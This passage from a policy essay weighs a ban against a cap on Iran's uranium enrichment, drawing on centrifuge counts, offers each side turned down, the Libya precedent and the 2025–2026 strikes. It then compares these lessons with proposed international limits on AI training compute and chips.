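If inspectors returned, they could check the uranium more easily than the centrifuges, because they could weigh and sample whatever Iran presented and compare it with the pre-war total. Before the war they had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the other 8 kg. They would need to find nearly all of it, because if Iran presented only 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would be almost one significant quantity. Iran might say, perhaps truthfully, that the missing material was under rubble. Inspectors have no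 reliable total for centrifuges, so under either a ban or a cap they would have to start from Iran's own account of how many it had made.

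## Whether zero can be obtained, and what the demand has cost

Supporters of a cap often argue that when governments held out for zero enrichment, Iran ended up enriching more. In October 2003 Iran was finishing its first cascade of 164 centrifuges, and ten years later it had almost 19,500 centrifuges. The demand for zero did not necessarily cause this increase, and the dates only partly fit the argument.

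### Centrifuges from 2003 to 2025

Most of the table's figures come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025), which follows the IAEA's reports. The figures for 2007 to 2011 cover only the main plant at Natanz. For the 2013 peak, *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013) lists machines at Natanz and Fordow that add up to 19,466. The last row adds up the counts for each centrifuge model in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), and some of those counts are estimates.

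| Date | Installed | Enriching uranium | What Washington or its partners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 164, nearly complete | A few, in tests | A halt |
| November 2007 | At least 2,952 | 2,952 | A halt, backed by UN sanctions |
| June 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | A halt, though Obama had begun to consider limits |
| November 2011 | About 8,000 | 6,208 | A halt first, with limited enrichment possible later |
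| November 2013 | 19,466 | About 10,000 | A cap, under negotiation |
| February 2016 | 6,104 | 5,060 | A cap, in force |
| May 2025 | About 21,950 | About 18,000 | Zero again |

Iran had only 13% more centrifuges in 2025 than in 2013, but they could do about five times as much enrichment, because most of them were advanced models.

Iran was planning its plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges before anyone demanded zero enrichment, so at most the demand could have blocked an agreement that would have restrained Iran. Agreements did restrain it, as the number of centrifuges barely changed during the suspension of 2003–2005 and fell by two-thirds under the JCPOA. The number rose between agreements, except during a lull around 2010, when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz.

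The demand for zero helped to open the first of those gaps, because the Europeans would not accept any enrichment plant in 2005, but it explains less of what followed. Of the centrifuges Iran had in 2013, it installed 63% after June 2009, when Washington was already moving towards a cap. Growth also continued after Obama privately accepted enrichment, probably by March 2013. Iran added more than 1,800 centrifuges of its oldest model at Natanz between May and August of that year, then only four more by November. Hassan Rouhani became president that August, which fits the timing of the slowdown better than Obama's message does.

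The evidence after 2018 is also mixed. The number of advanced centrifuges began rising in autumn 2019, faster than before the JCPOA, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges*. By then Trump had left the deal and was demanding zero enrichment. FDD's *Exploiting America’s Declining Pressure* (2024) places the main escalation later, after Joe Biden's election. In December 2020 Iran passed a law ordering at least 1,000 IR-2m machines within three months. But the law came five days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and while Trump's sanctions were still in force. The timing does not show whether Iranian legislators were reacting to the killing, the sanctions or the prospect of a milder president.

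Iran installed most of the new centrifuges under Biden, who wanted to restore the cap on enrichment. The damage after 2018 therefore came more from breaking a working agreement than from demanding zero enrichment, though Trump did both within two weeks.

### What each side turned down

| Date | Terms available | Who declined | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | A plant of about 3,000 centrifuges, with all its product made into fuel rods | The Europeans | 5,060 running centrifuges under the JCPOA |
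| July 2008 | A freeze on expansion, with about 3,300 machines running, while preliminary talks began | Iran | About 10,000 running by 2013 |
| October 2009 | Export of most of Iran's enriched uranium in return for reactor fuel | Iran, after agreeing in principle | Enrichment to 20% from February 2010 |
| January 2022 | A Russian draft of an interim cap in return for frozen oil money | Iran, reportedly | A 60% stock that grew from 33 kg that February to 441 kg in June 2025 |
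| February 2026 | A pause of some years, dilution of the 60% uranium and limited enrichment afterwards | The United States | War, and then a memorandum that left enrichment to be discussed |

The first row is the strongest evidence against holding out for zero. In 2005 Iran was asking to run about three-fifths as many centrifuges as the JCPOA later allowed, and it had hardly any experience of operating them. The plant it proposed would also have needed more time than the JCPOA's to produce enough material for a bomb.

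The JCPOA was much stricter than Iran's 2005 proposal in other ways. It fixed limits for ten to 15 years and restricted advanced centrifuges, whereas the proposal set no ceiling on later growth. The Europeans could perhaps have negotiated such terms in 2005, when Iran had less to bargain with, but they did not try because they wanted Iran to have no enrichment plant at all.

Rising Western demands do not fully explain the history of the talks, because Iran also refused offers. The freeze it rejected in 2008 would have left it with a running plant smaller than the one it accepted in 2015. In 2022 the talks stalled over matters other than enrichment: the American listing of the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, and Iran's insistence that the IAEA close its investigation of undeclared sites.

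DeCamp (2026), in *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment*, argues that Vance's position in October 2026 was close to what Iran had offered before the war. The comparison is fair for the uranium stockpile, since Iran had already offered to dilute its 60% stock. Iran was also reportedly ready to return to 3.67% enrichment. But the plan it presented on 26 February had a 20% ceiling, which is hard to call a meaningful cut.

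If Vance would accept a small enrichment plant, Washington was asking in October for roughly what it could have pursued in February, though Iran's known plants were now in ruins. If he meant that Iran may never rebuild them, the American demand had not changed. Iran had not changed its position on the principle. DeCamp reports that an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that same week that Iran would not compromise on recognition of its right to enrich, though the details could be settled later.

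### Whether firmer pressure could have worked

Nobody tested Iran's offers, and the Fordow enrichment plant is a reason to doubt the one from 2005. Iran says it began building Fordow in 2007, but the IAEA has evidence of an earlier start. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the number Iranian diplomats had mentioned to the Europeans. If the Europeans had agreed, Iran might have run one plant of that size openly and built another in secret, using lawful orders for parts to hide the unlawful ones.

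Advocates of zero enrichment can also argue that the heaviest pressure on Iran never lasted as long as two years. The European Union's ban on Iranian oil took effect in July 2012, when Iran already had thousands of centrifuges running, and the interim deal began to ease sanctions in January 2014. Trump ended the last waivers for buyers of Iranian oil in May 2019, and Biden took office twenty months later. Iranian leaders could reasonably expect to outlast each campaign, so they had little reason to give up enrichment permanently.

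Fear of attack may have influenced Iran more than sanctions did. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, six months after American troops took Baghdad, and American intelligence agencies later judged with high confidence that it had also halted its weapons programme that autumn. In February 2026, a week after Trump set a deadline for a deal, an Iranian official first spoke of a limited freeze, which Tehran had earlier ruled out. On this view, half-hearted efforts could not obtain zero enrichment, but a steady, credible threat of attack might have done so if combined with sanctions that lasted beyond one presidency.

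The argument is serious, but the evidence for its last step is missing. Sanctions and threats got Iran to suspend enrichment, accept limits and discuss a pause, but never to offer to stop for good, even after two wars. A threat also works only if the other side believes that giving way will avert the attack. Israel struck in June 2025 two days before a scheduled round of talks, and the 2026 war began two days after a session in Geneva. These attacks made it hard for Iranian officials who had argued for concessions to claim that talking had kept the country safe.

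### Libya's renunciation

Libya did give up everything. Muammar Gaddafi's officials began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. That October, Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's network on board. On 19 December Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft were carrying the equipment to Tennessee. Washington then lifted most of its sanctions and in 2006 restored full diplomatic relations.

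Libya is the best support for the claim that pressure can secure zero enrichment. It faced sanctions, exposure of its nuclear program and a visible threat of force at the same time. Inspectors could confirm the result because the government wanted them to, and the equipment left the country, so nobody had to guard it.

Gaddafi gave up much less than Iran would. Libya had ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges but had never run an enrichment plant, and it depended on foreign suppliers for nearly everything. Few Libyans would lose their work, and there was no domestic industry to be proud of. By late 2003, Iran made its own centrifuges, had mines and a large enrichment hall under construction, and had done years of research. If the Libyan method could ever have worked on Iran, it was probably around then.

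In March 2011 NATO began bombing Libya during an uprising, and that October rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. NATO acted because he was attacking his own population, more than seven years after the nuclear deal, and crates of unassembled centrifuges would not have protected him. But Ali Khamenei told Iranians that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West for nothing that lasted, and North Korea's foreign ministry called the bargain a way of disarming a country before attacking it. Iran's leaders were already using Libya as a warning when Netanyahu said in April 2025 that he wanted a Libyan-style agreement, with Iran's sites blown up under American supervision.

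Iran's experience since then complicates that lesson, because keeping its plants did not protect Khamenei either. Eric Brewer, in a study of Iran as a "threshold state", one able to build a bomb quickly, notes that this position can deter enemies but also invite a preventive attack, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/18/26* (2026). A cautious official in Tehran could conclude that stopping short of a weapon is the dangerous choice, and then favor either building one or giving up the ability to do so. Giving it up would look safer than building a bomb only if the promises made in return could survive a change of government in Washington, which the JCPOA's did not.

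### What the strikes destroyed

Stricker and Dubowitz of FDD think force has already achieved what diplomacy could not. In *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, they write that Iran is "no longer enriching uranium" for the first time since 2006 and has no operating enrichment plant.

The June 2025 attacks damaged seven sites that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA. Three were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The other four converted uranium or made fuel, including the plant at Isfahan that produced gas for the centrifuges. Iran has no other known plant that can turn fresh uranium ore into that gas in quantity, but losing the plant did not stop Iran from using the nine tonnes of enriched uranium it already held as gas.

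The 2026 war added less to the damage at Iran's nuclear sites. In satellite images, the agency saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant in early March and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab later that month. Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr power station site, where one damaged structure stood about 350 metres from the reactor. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), analysts thought the attackers at Natanz may have been trying to bury the halls and anything still in them. Around Fordow, the attackers mostly hit air defences and a research centre.

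Estimates of the damage have differed from the start. Trump said in June 2025 that the American raid had "completely and totally obliterated" the main sites. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while a Pentagon assessment in July put it at about two years. Israeli intelligence considered that the sites were damaged but the programme was not destroyed. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later admitted that it was severe.

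Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding an industry with 20,000 centrifuges could easily take more than two years, but making one bomb from the surviving 60% uranium needs only a small hall. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told *The New York Times* in 2026, according to Ynet, that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year, perhaps "substantially less". The Arms Control Association estimated that about 100 advanced centrifuges and access to the stock would give Iran a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium within weeks. At 6.6 SWU a year each, 100 machines would need about five weeks to do the remaining 62 SWU, so the estimate is sound if the stock is usable.

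No public evidence shows that enrichment has resumed. In February 2026 the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell its purpose, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Ynet reported that, as of August, satellite images showed no new enrichment or attempt to retrieve the stored uranium, and that the above-ground centrifuge factories were still in ruins. These findings are encouraging for the known plants but are little help in judging whether enrichment is taking place in an underground hall.

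Analysts worry most about Pickaxe Mountain, about 1.5 km from Natanz. Its history weakens the case for relying on sabotage, because Iran announced that it would build a new assembly hall inside the mountains two months after an explosion wrecked the one at Natanz in July 2020. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building there in 2026 than in any earlier period. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported on a CNN study of July 2026 that found repairs there and at Parchin, a military complex, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. The same newspaper's *Iran moved enriched uranium centrifuges to Natanz, Israeli, US officials assess* reported that Israeli and American officials believed Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. Ynet cites experts who did not think the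 site was working yet. Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

Stricker and Dubowitz's claim that the strikes did more than diplomacy ever did is too broad. It holds for running centrifuges, at least for now, since the JCPOA left 5,060 of them enriching and bombing apparently left none at the known plants. But diplomacy did more to reduce Iran's uranium stock, which matters more than the centrifuges to how fast Iran could make one bomb. Before the JCPOA took effect, Iran shipped out 98% of its low-enriched uranium, including more than 11 tonnes in a single consignment to Russia, and inspectors confirmed it. The attacks are not known to have removed any of the 60% stock, and inspectors can no longer say where it is.

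Zero by force may also have to be repeated, as Trump's threats against Pickaxe Mountain suggest.

### Costs on each side

Iran has suffered the most. Sanctions halved its oil exports before 2013 and tightened again after 2018. The war of June 2025 killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by its government's count, and the next war began with the death of Iran's supreme leader. DeCamp writes that the opening attacks of 2026 also hit an elementary school and killed at least 120 children. Iran has lost most of its nuclear industry, which took decades to build and had never supplied the Bushehr power plant with fuel.

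Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025. Iran also attacked an American base in Qatar that month and targets in several Gulf states the following year. Its closure of the Strait of Hormuz has hurt countries with no part in the dispute. The United States and Israel have also lost the information they used to get from regular inspections.

The dispute over enrichment caused only part of this harm. It plainly led to the bombing of Natanz and Fordow and to much of the loss of inspection. The sanctions are harder to attribute, because Washington imposed some of them over terrorism and human rights, and Trump left the JCPOA partly over missiles and Iran's armed allies. Israel had already bombed a building at Parchin in October 2024 in response to an Iranian missile attack, without any breakdown in nuclear talks. Fighting resumed in July 2026 over shipping. An agreed cap on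 enrichment would have removed only one of several reasons for war.

Iran shares responsibility with Washington for the consequences. It chose to enrich uranium to 60%, which none of its reactors required, and this made an attack more likely. Both governments treated the question of Iran's right to enrich as worth risking a war.

### Which alternatives can be judged

The firmest conclusion is that Iran would probably have kept to the JCPOA's main limits for longer if the United States had stayed in the deal. Iran kept to them for a year even after losing the benefits. Had it continued, it would have entered 2025 with about 5,000 old centrifuges enriching uranium and no more than 300 kg of low-enriched gas.

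Stricker and Dubowitz reply with a projection of how far the programme could have grown from 2026 onwards as the limits expired. The deal did allow growth, but Iran's own plan, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016, was to install 2,500 to 3,500 advanced machines between 2027 and 2029, each up to five times as productive as the old ones. At most, that would provide about 16,000 SWU a year, a third of the capacity Iran had in mid-2025. Beyond 2031, when the caps on enrichment level and stockpile were due to end, the projection depends on what Iran would have chosen to do, which nobody knows.

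A deal on Iran's terms in 2005 is harder to assess. It would probably have slowed the open programme, since Iran was offering to start small and let inspectors stay at the plant. There is not enough evidence to tell whether it would have prevented Fordow, or whether more pressure would have obtained zero enrichment. Libya is a single case and had far less to surrender, and no one has applied severe sanctions and a steady threat to Iran for long enough to learn the result.

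The February 2026 talks provide the least evidence. Acton concludes from nearly 25 years of diplomacy that precise agreements succeed, even permissive ones, and vague ones fail. The JCPOA and the Paris Agreement both fit that rule. Parts of Iran's offer were precise, but the two sides had not agreed on a text and later disagreed about what they had discussed. More weeks of talks might have produced a deal, or they might have ended as the June memorandum did, with both governments signing a sentence about enrichment that each interpreted differently.

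## What the Iran case suggests for limits on AI development

Governments that want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would face a choice like the one over Iran's centrifuges, between prohibiting a dangerous activity altogether and permitting some of it under inspection. Several recent proposals borrow from nuclear agreements, and some cite Iran. The comparison is most useful for identifying terms that an AI agreement would need but the JCPOA did not.

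### A draft treaty, a public statement and a threat

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The proposal measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

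Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model. These limits are strict, given that 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶.

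The draft also covers the specialised chips that do the training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to move them there and submit a register. Factories could still make chips that inspectors could track, and people could still use existing models. Research into more efficient training or better chips would stop. The treaty would have no expiry date, and a country leaving it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Iran faced no such exit term, and in 2019 it still had thousands of centrifuges in storage.

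A shorter text, published in October 2025, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

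The statement only weakly resembles a demand for zero enrichment. It prohibits an end product, as the NPT prohibits Iran from making a bomb, but doesn't specify which training runs should stop, so someone could sign it and favour either a cap on training or a complete halt. Its two conditions are closer to the terms the six powers set in 2006, when Iran could resume enrichment only after "international confidence" had returned. As in 2006, the conditions come with no test for whether they have been met.

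Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to carry out such a prohibition on superintelligence, which they would enforce by capping training. They considered and rejected the nearest AI equivalent of zero enrichment, which was to shut down the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that governments would keep a promise to stop. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They compare the covert methods to the Stuxnet attack on Natanz.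 They also hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to admit inspectors, who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service.

Iran's experience counts against that hope. Bombing stopped its known centrifuges, but Iran then shut inspectors out of the damaged sites, citing the threat of further attack. The case is an imperfect test, because Iran could not disable American nuclear plants in return, whereas the United States and China could each damage the other's data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow AI development but finds a permanent halt implausible. It warns that if developers learned to resist hacking, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either.

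Scher and colleagues would keep force as a last resort and list the UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes as precedents. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can take such a step, not that it will work.

### Matching the parts

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on lessons from nuclear history for AI. She concludes that the comparison can help even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes furthest in matching particular nuclear methods to methods for AI. In the table, "inference" marks a parallel based on the terms of the agreements rather than on a source.

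| Iran | AI | Who draws the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on enrichment level | Cap on training FLOP | Inference |
| Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Centrifuges | Advanced chips | Inference |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | Model weights | Inference |
| Better centrifuges | Better chips and better algorithms | Inference |
| Accounting for nuclear material | Registers of chips | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
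| Swabs for traces of uranium | Monitoring of electricity use | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Secret plants | Secret data centres | Inference |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". That is sensible advice about smuggling, but a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it isn't used up as it works. A limit on chips therefore slows training but does not cap the total computation used. The JCPOA limited both centrifuges and enriched uranium for a similar reason.

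Advanced chips are probably easier to count than Iran's centrifuges. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, Brundage points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies its most important machines. Iran made centrifuges in its own workshops, and the IAEA lost track of how many it had. Scher and colleagues caution that China is building its own chip industry.

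A model's weights resemble enriched uranium because most of the work has already been done. Someone who copies the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can skip that training, much as Iran could skip 98% of the enrichment work by starting with uranium enriched to 60%. The draft's separate limit on retraining therefore serves a similar purpose to the JCPOA's limit on the uranium stockpile.

The parallel does not extend to getting rid of the stock. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what left. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the draft, puts the weights of leading open models at around a terabyte. That would fit on a portable drive, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can also run on a cluster of just a few. Barnett concludes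 that a limit has to be in place before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to watch everyone able to run it.

Secret data centres, like secret enrichment plants, are harder to find when they are small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days but need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. As with Iran's hypothetical hidden hall, the starting material makes more difference than the machines. Operators who started from copied weights could use up the draft's whole retraining allowance of 10²³ FLOP on those chips in 28 hours.

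### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halves every N months, then after t months a training run at a fixed cap C can achieve what would have taken

C × 2^(t/N)

at the start. The table applies this to the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Halving time | Yearly reduction | Equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after three years | Time to match a 10²⁶ run of today |
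|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 2 months | 60 times | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. The tenfold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The fastest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving.

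To keep the same ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. At the tenfold rate, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week, and the draft lets people own that many without telling anyone. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters too small to find reliably.

Better centrifuges let Iran do the same enrichment work sooner, and better chips let AI developers do the same computation sooner. Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed, and enrichment has no exact equivalent. If physics allowed the work of enriching uranium to fall threefold each year, the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity would drop to 200 in three years, and the plant that the JCPOA permitted could finish in 16 days instead of 14 months. The 3.67% cap could stay fixed for 15 years because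 the work needed to enrich uranium beyond that level does not shrink.

A cap might loosen more slowly than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. If a cap kept training runs from growing, developers would gain less from such innovations. Epoch AI takes the finding seriously but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the results were extrapolated to 10²³. Models also kept improving over the past year without much growth in the size of training runs, so a government should not count on a cap to stop progress in algorithms.

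Like the JCPOA's limits on testing advanced centrifuges, the draft's research ban is meant to slow the loosening directly. It would be harder to check, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, whereas Iran needed visible machines to test a new centrifuge design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also securing existing algorithms and data, and limiting the spread of AI systems that could do the forbidden research.

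### Where the comparison fails

Iran could give up enrichment and still run its power plant on imported fuel, but AI has so many uses that any cap would mean losing some benefit. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, considers it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" method to a general-purpose technology, and thinks that slowing other countries would favour China. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful abilities and the United States' lead. Countries with few chips could rent access to foreign models, which is a little like importing fuel, but they might worry, as Iran does, that the supplier would cut them off.

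AI also has no agreed threshold for danger. The IAEA can count 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, and the dispute over that figure is about how much less would be enough. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they chose FLOP because it is easy to measure. Testing the finished model cannot settle whether it is dangerous, because *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* finds that evaluators cannot yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an AI breakout time. Brundage thinks some critical change might take months, or only seconds.

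The greatest political difference is that an AI agreement would have to bind the strongest states. Under the JCPOA, the other parties could outvote Iran on access to a suspected site. The MIRI draft would require a government to admit inspectors within 24 hours, compared with the JCPOA's 24 days, but only after the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the same weakness in the nuclear system, where states with nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies.

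Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are therefore a better guide to how the United States and China might limit each other's AI development. Hatz describes a study that attributes the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. Iran is more relevant to how the United States and China might treat a third country that refused to join an agreement.

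### The arguments for a ban and for a cap

Uncertainty about the danger is a stronger argument for a ban on AI training than for a ban on enrichment. If governments set an AI cap too high, they might discover the mistake only after someone had trained a model that nobody could recall. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal may make breakout time too short because it leaves chips in place. Iran's record gives that worry some support, since its breakout time fell to about a week within three years of its first breach of the JCPOA's limits. A ban may also be easier to adopt early. Barnett expects societies to depend more on AI as it spreads, which would make stopping harder. Similarly, the Europeans were asking Iran to give up far less when it had 164 centrifuges than Washington was when it had 20,000.

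But a ban restrains nobody if the main developers refuse it, and Iran refused a permanent ban on enrichment despite sanctions and two wars. The governments that held out for zero enrichment had no agreed limits in the meantime. A cap gives states something to gain by agreeing. Scher and colleagues count the supervised use of chips as a reason to join their treaty, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a similar bargain in the NPT, which gives countries that renounce nuclear weapons access to peaceful technology. Permitted training would also help inspectors, who could test medium-sized models to learn how fast algorithms were improving. Without lawful training to examine, they would have less warning that a secret project needed fewer chips than before. And if fears about AI proved exaggerated, a cap would have sacrificed less than a ban.

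These arguments answer different questions, so both can be right. The Iran case favors the cap's supporters on what a government will sign, and the ban's supporters on how quickly a limit can fail if the parties leave the industry intact. It is poor evidence on whether a cap could keep AI safe, because the JCPOA's designers knew they were trying to prevent a bomb and knew how much enrichment a bomb would take.

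A fixed cap on AI training becomes looser as algorithms improve, and a veto could prevent it from being tightened. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could thus weaken the treaty by doing nothing. The JCPOA's snapback avoided a similar problem by making the return of sanctions the default. An AI agreement could likewise have the cap fall each year by a set factor unless both governments agreed to hold it.
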